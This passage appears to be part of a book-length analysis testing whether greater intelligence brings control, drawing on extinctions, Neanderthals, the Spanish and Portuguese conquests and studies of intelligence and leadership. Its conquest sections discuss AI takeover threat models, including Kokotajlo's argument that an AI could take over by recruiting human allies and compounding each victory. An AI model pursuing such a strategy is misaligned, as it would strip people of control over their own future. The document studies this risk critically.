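A diet made up largely of mammoth suggests hunting, though it doesn't prove it, because a rare animal would probably leave too few carcasses for people to live mainly by scavenging them. Potter's dates also support the case for hunting, since the large animals disappeared after people had arrived in each region: about 13,300 years ago in Alaska, 12,800 years ago further south in North America and 11,600 years ago in South America. There is even less direct evidence in Australia, where, according to *Australia’s First Peoples*, it remains controversial whether people hunted or butchered the extinct giant animals.

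Hunters needn't have killed many animals to cause an extinction, which may be why there are so few kill sites. If a population of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 5 percent, it shrinks by about 2 percent a year, halves in 35 years and is gone in about 450. Rabbits breed fast enough that the same hunters could kill 5 percent of them every year indefinitely.

If Potter is right, the first Americans wiped out their main source of food. They determined the mammoths' fate without planning to, like the town that drained its marsh. But this is a poor example of steering, because the people with the power can hardly have wanted that result.

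Newcomers without much intelligence can also cause extinctions. The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs has driven dozens of species to extinction on several continents. Humans, by contrast, caused extinctions in deserts, rainforests, grasslands and tundra, and on islands they could reach only by building boats. A species that depended on one skill, such as climbing trees at night, couldn't have done that, so the extinctions do suggest that humans had some flexible ability.

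The extinction record can't show which human trait was responsible. Human arrivals on different islands and continents come close to repeating the same experiment, which makes it much easier to tell the effect of people from the effect of climate. But the same species arrived each time, always with language, fire, weapons and a habit of working in groups. To learn what intelligence alone contributed, one would have to vary it while keeping the other traits the same.

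### The weight of people and cattle

Wild mammals on land and in the sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led the study, puts wild mammals at 60 million. On land alone, people and livestock make up 98 percent of mammal weight and wild mammals 2 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025).

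These figures are rough. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend an earlier estimate and reject as unreasonably high their critics' method, which gives 55 million tonnes for 158 wild species alone. Even if the critics are right and all 55 million tonnes are on land, the wild share there rises only to about 5 percent. Comparisons with the more distant past are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses a widely quoted claim that large land mammals, including people, now weigh 4.5 times as much in total as before the great extinctions. It notes that the media have largely ignored how uncertain the pre-extinction figure is.

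Cattle make up 38 percent of the weight of all mammals and people 36 percent, according to Our World in Data. Cattle are so numerous because people want beef and milk, which means a species' share of the weight doesn't measure its control. The figures are still useful because they show that most of the land serves human purposes, and that the balance changed far too recently for better brains to explain it.

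### Gorillas under protection

Shah recounts in *Can We Really Control AI?* that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and that conservation has since brought them back to around 1,000. A silverback can lift about three times as much as a champion weightlifter, but Shah writes that the species' survival "hinges on what humans decide to do or not do".

Martha Robbins and colleagues showed in 2011 how much the recovery depended on constant human attention. In the Virunga mountains, gorilla groups that rangers and researchers visited every day grew by about 4 percent a year over several decades. Vets treated these gorillas for snare wounds and lung infections. Groups that nobody visited shrank by a little under 1 percent a year, though their gorillas were no less intelligent.

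Most gorillas get far less care than this. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, at more than 300,000, but a large survey in 2018 found that they were declining by 2.7 percent a year, a rate that halves a population in about 25 years. The causes include poaching and Ebola, which no human chose.

Mountain gorillas are good evidence for the claim about control, since people caused most of their decline and then most of their recovery. They also show that a species under another's control need not lose everything. However, their recovery depended on what people happened to care about. Tourists will pay over a thousand dollars to spend an hour with a mountain gorilla, but most beetle species attract no comparable spending.

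### Elephants, cats and emus

Among other animals, it's hard to find a link between intelligence and dominance. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Elephants do affect some beetles a great deal. When the giant plant-eaters died out, some large dung beetles that depended on them died out too, according to Svenning and colleagues. But an equally large and much less intelligent animal would have supported those beetles just as well.

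Supporters of the argument have two reasonable replies. The first is that elephants and beetles rarely want the same thing, so they seldom compete. The second is that intelligence may bring dominance only once it is great enough for knowledge to accumulate. But if extra intelligence makes no difference between a beetle and an elephant and a huge difference between an ape and a human, the argument again rests on a single case, that of humans.

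On a graph of dominance against intelligence, other species would form a long, flat row of points, with humans far above them at the right-hand end. A curve that keeps rising would fit these points and would put more intelligent machines as far above people as people are above elephants. A step that levels off after humans, as Vinding's view suggests, would fit equally well. More facts about other species won't settle which is right, because the two curves differ only above the human level of intelligence.

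Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gives counterexamples from humans' dealings with animals in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk. He says Stephen Hawking could spend his whole career studying cat behaviour and still not persuade a cat to get into its carrier. Einstein could force a cat in, but he would be using his muscles, not his intelligence. In the 1930s, the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were damaging crops, but the emus scattered and the army failed to defeat them.

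The cat gets its way only for an afternoon, while its owner decides whether it will ever have kittens and which country it will live in. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the institute that published Armstrong's book, adds that a machine without hands could hire someone to deal with the cat. It also points out that people are easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. A cat can't be persuaded to do a favour today by the promise of a bribe next week.

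MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. The rest of the story supports this. The army's 1932 campaign consisted of only a major, two soldiers and two machine guns, and it killed perhaps a thousand birds. The authorities later relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. Emus are still common in Australia mainly because nobody is trying to wipe them out.

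Rats, MIRI's other example, are harder to fit to its argument. People have gone from clubs and cats to traps, poison and birth control, yet almost every city still has rats. Conservationists have cleared them from whole islands, including South Georgia in the South Atlantic, but only by spreading poison everywhere a rat might live. Being much cleverer than an opponent doesn't guarantee control when the opponent hides well, breeds fast and lives in places the cleverer side needs to keep intact. Like rats, humans are numerous and widespread, but they breed as slowly as mammoths did.

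### How long a lineage lasts

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), David Klotz questions the value of general intelligence. He thinks people judge success by the things humans happen to be good at, and suggests that a cheetah that could reason about evolution might decide speed was the most valuable trait. He therefore measures success by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria have nothing like general intelligence, but horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

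Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, along with its after-effects, killed about 76 percent of all species. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or in water. The mammals that survived had modest brains, and mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz cites another study in which mammals with larger brains for their size faced a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

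The comparison of ages is unfair. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a family of species and cyanobacteria are a far larger group. No living species of horseshoe crab is anywhere near 450 million years old, and the human line is just as old as theirs if traced back through fish. Klotz himself warns of survivorship bias, because the dull lineages that lasted are easy to see and the many that died out are not. *Homo sapiens* is also only 300,000 years old, so its age doesn't show how long it can last.

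No species in an earlier mass extinction had telescopes or rockets. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. That is still a long way from preventing an extinction. Klotz accepts that intelligence might prevent one and calls this the most compelling objection to his argument. He answers that intelligence seems to create such dangers faster than it removes them.

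The finding about large brains may even support the steering-wheel argument. Most threats to mammals today come from people, who clear forests and hunt. Apes, elephants and whales are among the most intelligent animals, and many of them are threatened with extinction. Their intelligence evidently gives them little protection against a more intelligent species that hunts them or takes their land.

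A species can survive for a long time without controlling its future. Even if horseshoe crabs outlast humans by 100 million years, they will have spent the human era in whatever shallow water people left them, while drug companies caught hundreds of thousands of them a year and drew their blood to test vaccines for contamination. A species that dominates only briefly can also drive others to extinction. Moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, had lived there for millions of years but were gone within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival. If machines took control and then destroyed themselves within a century, this would confirm Klotz's doubts about intelligence, but humans might be extinct by then.

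### The Neanderthals

In all these cases, humans are so much cleverer than the other species that it's easy to credit intelligence with the result. The Neanderthals are a harder case because their brains were as large as those of modern humans. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving in numbers. According to *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe*, they were top carnivores and hunted straight-tusked elephants, the largest animals around.

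The Neanderthals may have lost to a more numerous rival, or to a run of bad luck that would have wiped them out even without a rival. Bostrom assumes in his question about the off switch that they lost to a cleverer one.

In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with no modern humans in the model. They based birth and death rates largely on those of living hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When they added the difficulty of finding a mate in a sparse population, groups of up to 1,000 could die out. When they also added random variation in births, deaths and sex ratios, populations of every size they tested could die out.

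This shows that the Neanderthals could have died out without any competition, but it doesn't show that they did. They had been few for hundreds of thousands of years and had survived several ice ages, so it would be quite a coincidence if they had died out on their own just as modern humans were moving in. It is more plausible that the newcomers took some of the best valleys and the remaining bands became too small and too far apart to recover. Genetic work fits this. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described Thorin, a late Neanderthal from a cave in southern France, whose people had apparently not interbred with other Neanderthals for some 50,000 years, although others lived within a couple of weeks' walk.

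One group can also replace another that is equally able because more of its members keep arriving. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed this in 2017 with a model in which neither species had any advantage, but modern humans kept migrating from Africa. For example, if newcomers take over 1 percent of the remaining Neanderthal territories in each generation, purely by chance, and no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere to take any back, Neanderthals will hold 37 percent of the land after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. After 300 generations, they will hold 5 percent. Someone who saw only the start and the end would naturally conclude that the newcomers were superior.

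Some Neanderthals joined modern human families. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. If the two populations had mixed completely, with ten modern humans for every Neanderthal, the figure would have been about 9 percent. Absorption therefore probably doesn't fully explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, although natural selection has also removed some of their genes since then.

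Other models of the Neanderthals' disappearance do require competition. Axel Timmermann's 2020 simulation, which included the changing climate, reproduced the disappearance realistically only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In 2021, Vaesen and two colleagues surveyed 216 specialists in human origins, who broadly agreed that the Neanderthals' small population was the main cause but were deeply divided over whether competition with modern humans played any part.

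Even if competition was decisive, modern humans need not have won it through better brains. If Henrich is right about group size, a modest difference in numbers could have grown into a large difference in tools. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* describes a simulation of how hunting and grazing shaped the vegetation recorded in ancient pollen. If people did not also burn the land, the simulation matched the pollen only when Neanderthal hunters cut the amount that large animals ate by 20 to 25 percent, and modern human hunters after the last ice age cut it by 80 to 90 percent. Some of the changes attributed to people may have had other causes, but a difference that large is hard to explain by brain size, which was similar in the two peoples.

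An earlier meeting of the two species had a different result. Modern humans were living in what is now Israel roughly 120,000 to 90,000 years ago. By about 60,000 years ago they seem to have gone, and Neanderthals were living in the same area. These early modern humans had brains about as large as those of the people who later spread across Europe, although the shape of the human braincase kept changing in the meantime. A species can therefore lose territory to a rival and later replace it, with no obvious change in either one's brain size.

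## Historical cases: small forces that conquered large societies

When one human society conquers another, nobody has good reason to think the winners are more intelligent. In *Burying the White Gods*, an article on the website Hall of Maat, the historian Camilla Townsend attributes the Spaniards' better technology in Mexico to causes unrelated to intelligence. She adds that the Mexicans saw the technological gap immediately and responded shrewdly.

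Conquests can show whether a small party with better technology, more experience and good plans can take control of a much larger one. People often doubt this is possible when they imagine a machine facing humanity's money, weapons and numbers. But control of whole continents has changed hands without any difference in intelligence, so conquests can't show that greater intelligence brings control. This also poses a problem for the steering-wheel argument.

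### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannons and just over a dozen horses. The Aztec Empire had several million people, perhaps 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades, fought Cortés in early September and then joined him. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans offered tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

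Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Matthew Restall, a historian of the conquest, rejects this story. According to a review in Not Even Past, Restall argues that Moctezuma kept the Spaniards near his zoo as additions to his collection.

In April 1520 about 900 more Spaniards landed with orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. In late May he surprised them with fewer than 300 of his own men and took most of the survivors into his army. But Tenochtitlan soon rose against him, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, losing perhaps a thousand men and several thousand Tlaxcalan allies. Tlaxcala took in those who escaped. If it had changed sides again that week, the expedition would probably have ended.

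Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, though it killed many of Cortés's allies too. In late May 1521 Cortés began a siege with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 50,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The city surrendered on 13 August.

### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro had fewer men but was luckier. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had spread south ahead of the Europeans. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, it killed the Inca ruler Wayna Qhapaq in 1528. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived.

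On 16 November 1532, the Inca ruler Atahualpa came to the square at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, to meet 168 Spaniards led by Francisco Pizarro. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed at least 2,000 and seized Atahualpa. No Spaniard died. The Inca army outside the town didn't attack, perhaps out of fear for his safety. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for eight months and then executed him. With help from Atahualpa's enemies, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533.

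Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes the ambush as only one part of the conquest. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco for ten months. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and in January 1537 he defeated 100 Spaniards and some 30,000 local auxiliaries. But he couldn't retake the city, so he withdrew to the mountains, where an Inca state survived until 1572.

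### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. With help from local rivals of the ports' rulers, he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz in 1515. He failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea.

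Philip Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* that disease gave the Portuguese no advantage in South Asia, because people there were immune too. Albuquerque's victories are therefore a useful test of the idea that disease explains every success by a small force. However, he took harbours and left the empires behind them standing, so his case doesn't show that a small force can conquer a large society without the help of an epidemic.

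| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europeans at the start | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | decisive | decisive | important |
| Epidemic among opponents | from 1520 | before he arrived | none |
| First great success | capital fell after 28 months | ruler captured on the day they met | Goa, 1510 |
| Resistance afterwards | wars until 1547 | Inca state until 1572 | inland empires never conquered |

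### Kokotajlo's precedents

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at AI Impacts, used these campaigns to argue that a new AI system could take over without godlike technology. Many people assume it would need such technology because it would start in a laboratory with hardly any resources and would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors succeeded even though they began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the countries they were invading, and fought one another along the way.

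Kokotajlo doesn't think their weapons were good enough to explain this. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He also asked what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico.

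He suggests that the missing factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy, gained through practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. The people they attacked had never dealt with anyone like them.

In a talk, Kokotajlo described a takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubles eight times has 128,000 members, which is within the range of estimates for Cortés's army at Tenochtitlan. So a formula that compares ability with fixed resources can badly underestimate an attacker whose resources grow as it wins. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers become the real rulers.

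This is a good argument against the claim that a takeover needs overwhelming force from the start. It is less convincing about where a machine's advantage would come from. Kokotajlo says no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, but that an intelligence advantage might bring the same benefits. That may be true, but the conquests can't test it.

Several readers objected that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. The caveat seems right for Mexico and Peru. Even an empire that had lost nine tenths of its strength would have been far larger than Pizarro's company, but an epidemic that kills a ruler and starts a war between his heirs does more damage than the death toll suggests, because it leaves people unsure whom to obey.

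### Whose conquest it was

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall argues that small bands of Spaniards did not bring down great empires quickly. Many thousands of native and black allies fought alongside them, and native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press, gives figures for the siege. Fewer than 1 percent of the attackers were Spanish. In one battle at the end of June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company. They executed the captives on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the attackers then went home, and came back in July once the defenders had retreated to one district of the island. Evidently they were not under Spanish command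 and were siding with the likely winner.

The Spaniards still did not control Mexico when Tenochtitlan fell. By Restall's dating, the wars in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years. He thinks the conquest looks astonishing partly because veterans seeking posts wrote their accounts to promote themselves. Some of Kokotajlo's amazement may therefore come from their self-promotion.

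Kokotajlo and Restall agree that allies were crucial and that the Spanish invasion caused massive disruption. They differ over who was using whom. According to a study guide from SuperSummary, Cortés claimed to have devised the alliance with Tlaxcala himself, whereas Restall stresses that the Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down the Aztecs and that recruiting local allies was established Spanish practice. This last point supports Kokotajlo's argument, because established practices come from experience. Technology also mattered, but mainly for survival. According to an excerpt on the blog Far Outliers (2012), steel weapons let Spaniards hold out until native allies could save them.

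Restall's correction changes the account of how the Aztecs fell much more than the account of who ruled afterward. Carballo explains that Spain's allies misjudged the outcome because they had no reason to expect direct rule. Victorious states in Mesoamerica collected taxes but didn't try to run their subjects' politics, religion or economy. Tlaxcala negotiated partial self-government for the rest of the century. The rulers of Huejotzingo, another ally, had to petition the king in 1560, reminding him that in all the wars "we never abandoned or left them".

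### Allies for a newcomer

If Kokotajlo is right, a moderate lead in technology and cunning may be enough for a machine to gain control. On Restall's account, the machine would also need many of the people it later displaces to fight on its side first. This sounds reassuring as long as one pictures humanity against a machine, since few people would knowingly join the machine.

The Tlaxcalans didn't think they were joining foreigners against their own people. Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012) quotes a passage from Restall's book in which the Maya of Calkini regard the Nahua warriors who came with the Spaniards from central Mexico as no less foreign than the Spaniards. Only the Spaniards lumped them together as "Indians". Similarly, a government that put an AI system in charge of its drones to defeat a rival would think it was using a tool against an enemy it had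 feared for decades, not betraying humanity.

AI systems might be divided as well. *Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* considers a world in which rival AI systems need human allies against each other, and a system that tries to take over too early may lose to a later one. People could then bargain with both sides. The Incas' experience is discouraging, because Manco Inca sheltered fugitives from a war between Spanish factions and they murdered him.

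People today have two advantages that Moctezuma and Atahualpa lacked. They know how those alliances ended, and they own what the machines need to run. Nobody in Mexico could stop ships from leaving Cuba with more men and horses, but the owner of a data centre can cut off its power, at least until other people depend on what runs there.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the successes. He argues that the Americas had two great empires and both fell, and that there was only one Indian Ocean, so he didn't pick the Portuguese case from several. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

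The excerpt on Far Outliers says more definitely that "failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones." Its examples include early campaigns in Yucatan and the mountains of Oaxaca, and a disastrous journey into Amazonia. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the coast in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque also had failures, including an attack on Calicut and the loss of Goa within months of first taking it.

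These failures are to be expected if conquest works by doubling. A force that needs eight victories in a row will succeed 43 percent of the time if it has a 90 percent chance of winning each one, and 17 percent of the time if that chance is 80 percent. Cortés survived a catastrophic defeat only because he had somewhere to retreat to.

Defenders had to keep winning to stay independent. Francisco de Montejo failed twice to conquer Yucatan, but his son founded a Spanish capital there in 1542. The most centralised societies fell fastest, since whoever held the ruler or the capital took over a working system of taxes and labour. A Maya kingdom in the forests of Guatemala, which was hard to reach and had little that Spaniards wanted, lasted until 1697.

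### Trade, restraint and independence

AI Impacts lists the objection that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries have become independent. The survival of weaker countries doesn't contradict the steering-wheel argument, which is about control rather than extinction. Decolonisation is more of a problem for the argument, because it suggests that people can regain control after losing it. In 1945 about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories that other countries governed, compared with fewer than two million now.

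Unequal groups also often trade instead of fighting. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. In a passage from his book *Empires of the Weak*, quoted in New York Journal of Books, he says the Europeans knew they had little chance against the far larger forces of the Asian empires. That explains their deference, but it is evidence about how the weaker side behaves, not about whether the stronger side would choose to trade.

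The stronger side's restraint depends heavily on the cost of conquest. Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 10 a year, while conquest would bring in 30 and cost 25 in garrisons and revolts. Conquest would net only 5, half as much as trade. If better weapons and medicines cut the cost to 10, conquest would net 20, although the neighbour has done nothing to provoke an attack. Something similar happened in Africa, where Europeans governed about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine tenths in 1914, after quinine, steamships and machine guns had made conquest much cheaper.

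Some conquered peoples lost their land and most of their population. In 1835 about 900 Māori, many of them with guns, sailed to the Chatham Islands, where some 1,700 Moriori lived under a law that forbade killing. The Moriori met and decided to offer peace. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. In Tasmania, British settlers wanted pasture for their sheep and had little need for the inhabitants. Within about 30 years, violence and disease had reduced several thousand people to a few hundred. Both peoples have descendants today, but neither regained control of its islands.

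Being useful to a conqueror does not guarantee survival. The Spaniards in the Caribbean wanted the islanders' labour, but they worked many of them to death and massacred others. Winter, in *Conquest*, cites Bartolomé de Las Casas, a priest who was with the conquerors of Cuba and described wholesale slaughter there. Epidemics caused many of the remaining deaths.

Decolonisation went furthest where the rulers remained few and depended on the people they ruled. Fewer than 200,000 British people lived in India in the 1930s among roughly 350 million Indians, who supplied most of the soldiers, clerks and taxes. Staying became too expensive once enough Indians refused to cooperate and the Second World War had exhausted Britain. In Australia and the United States, independence went to the settlers, so counting independent countries exaggerates how often conquered peoples regained control.

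People ruled by machines might be in the Indians' position for as long as the machines needed their work, as Butler's machines did. If robots could do that work, people would be closer to the Tasmanians' position, and their safety would depend on the machines' aims.

Colonised peoples also recovered by learning what their rulers knew, and some countries learned it early enough to avoid conquest. Japan, which had seen British warships defeat China in the 1840s, copied Western weapons, factories and schools, and by 1895 it had a colony of its own. Japan closed a gap in knowledge in only a few decades, but people might not be able to close a gap in intelligence by studying, however hard they tried.

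## Intelligence and power among people

Conquests can't show whether greater intelligence brings control, but researchers can test people's intelligence within a single society and see who ends up in charge. The results are relevant to a common objection to the steering-wheel argument, that the cleverest people don't rule.

### Swedish politicians and chief executives

For decades, nearly every young man in Sweden took the same written test of reasoning before military service, usually at 18. The army converted the results to a score from 1 to 9. The middle 20 percent of men got a 5 and the top 4 percent got a 9. Higher scores led to better postings, so the men had a reason to try.

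*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who stood for a municipal council or for parliament from 1982 to 2010. Elected councillors scored higher than candidates who lost, mayors higher still, and members of parliament highest. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 points on an IQ scale. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family background can't explain most of the difference.

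However, doctors had the highest scores of any profession in the comparison, followed by academic economists and political scientists. Lawyers also scored higher than mayors.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same tests to compare 26,000 chief executives with 1.3 million other men. The median head of a large company (assets of at least 1.3 billion dollars) scored higher on the cognitive test than 83 percent of men. He ranked higher still on personality, above 92 percent of men. Army psychologists had based this rating on interviews with the conscripts, judging their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. In a formula for predicting who became a chief executive, personality got 58 percent of the weight, the cognitive test 31 percent and height 12 percent. An extra centimetre of height counted almost as much as an extra IQ point.

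The psychologists saw each man's test score before they interviewed him, so the personality rating may partly reflect intelligence. But even together, the three traits leave most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Some of them presumably preferred medicine or research, but for every head of a large company, more than 100 such men worked in lower-level management. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

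Both studies cover only men's test scores in a rich and peaceful democracy. Different abilities might matter in a country where people take power by force.

### Top earners

Income is a rougher measure of power than office, since a surgeon may earn more than the minister who sets the hospital's budget, but it allows comparisons across a whole population. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army test. Average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues wrote that extreme success is more likely driven by "family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

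This result has not held up in neighbouring Finland and Norway, where Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

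Nobody has explained the difference convincingly. Terviö (2023) called it a mystery in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early note on the Finnish figures. The wage data for that note gave everyone in the top 1 percent the same figure each year, so they couldn't show whether the highest earners in that group were cleverer than the rest of it. In all three countries, though, high earners are clearly more able than average, and a great many able men aren't high earners.

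### Leaders who are too clever

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation was 0.21 before they corrected for the fact that many studies cover only people with similar intelligence scores, such as managers. A correlation of 0 would mean that intelligence doesn't help predict who leads well, and 1 would mean that it predicts this perfectly. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the better leader about 59 percent of the time.

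The correlation was stronger when studies measured intelligence by other people's impressions instead of a test. Seeming clever may help, or people may assume that anyone in charge is clever. Timothy Judge told the University of Florida (2004) that intelligence helps a leader but "in and of itself is not enough".

It may even be possible for a leader to be too intelligent. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, asked the subordinates, peers and bosses of 379 mid-level managers how each manager behaved as a leader, and had IQ scores for 171 of the managers. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and the decline was statistically significant by 128.

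Dean Keith Simonton had predicted a curve like this in 1985. On his theory, people follow someone cleverer than they are, but only if they can understand what the person says, which he took to require a gap of no more than one standard deviation. Anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. If *z* is how many standard deviations the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below the leader, then

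influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less clever than the leader but close enough to follow. The second is the share who are cleverer. Influence is greatest at *z* = 1.2, where 31 percent can follow and 12 percent can criticise. At *z* = 3 almost no one can criticise, but only 2 percent can follow.

The study had only 171 test scores, so the falling part of the curve is uncertain. The curve also shows what colleagues thought of the managers, not what the managers achieved. John Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly by results. The theory also assumes that clever leaders can't simplify what they say without seeming condescending or unsophisticated. If they could, Antonakis and colleagues note, comprehension would stop mattering and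 more intelligence would never reduce influence. A language model can explain the same idea differently to a child and to a physicist without either needing to hear the other's version.

### A small gap and a large one

People have fairly similar abilities, so a weak link between intelligence and power among them is compatible with a strong link when the gap in intelligence is much larger. In boxing, for example, two fighters in the same weight class differ by at most a few kilos, and their weights do little to predict who will win, but a heavyweight has a large advantage over a flyweight.

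The correlation from the meta-analysis can illustrate this. Suppose a person's quality as a leader equals 0.27 times their ability plus the effect of everything else, with both ability and leadership in standard deviations. The chance that the more able of two people is the better leader then depends on the gap between them:

| Gap in ability (standard deviations) | Chance that the more able one leads better |
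| --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

No test can measure a gap of 10 standard deviations, and nobody knows whether the relationship would stay the same that far out. Simonton's formula gives the opposite result for large gaps, because nobody would understand the leader. But both calculations are about leading people who can choose whether to follow. Humans cleared the gorillas' forest without needing the gorillas to follow or understand them. Data on leadership are therefore much more relevant to a machine that would gain power by winning people over than to one that could build what it needed.

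So the objection that the cleverest people don't rule doesn't refute the claim that a very large gap in intelligence would bring control, but it works better against the claim that intelligence brings power by itself. Tens of thousands of Swedish men had the traits to run a large company and never ran one, perhaps because they lacked ambition, contacts or luck, or because somebody else already had the job. Yudkowsky and Soares, who count charm and political skill as intelligence, could reply that the army's test left out much of what matters. That would be fair, but power also depends on circumstances such as a vacancy or an inheritance, which no definition of intelligence can include.

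### Owners and managers

Less able people also routinely govern more able ones, usually on purpose. In Adams and colleagues' data, outside chief executives of family firms scored higher than the founders and heirs who ran their own firms. A family that hires such a person gets a more able manager but has to make sure the manager acts in the family's interest.

Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the work and wants different things. Ajeya Cotra's story of the eight-year-old who must hire someone to run his trillion-dollar company is an extreme case.

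In a more ordinary case, a shop owner hires a manager but can't tell whether the manager is working hard. The shop makes 200,000 dollars in a good year and 100,000 in a bad one, before the manager's pay. 80 percent of years are good if the manager works hard, and 50 percent if the manager coasts. Working hard is unpleasant, and the manager would need an extra 10,000 dollars to make it worthwhile.

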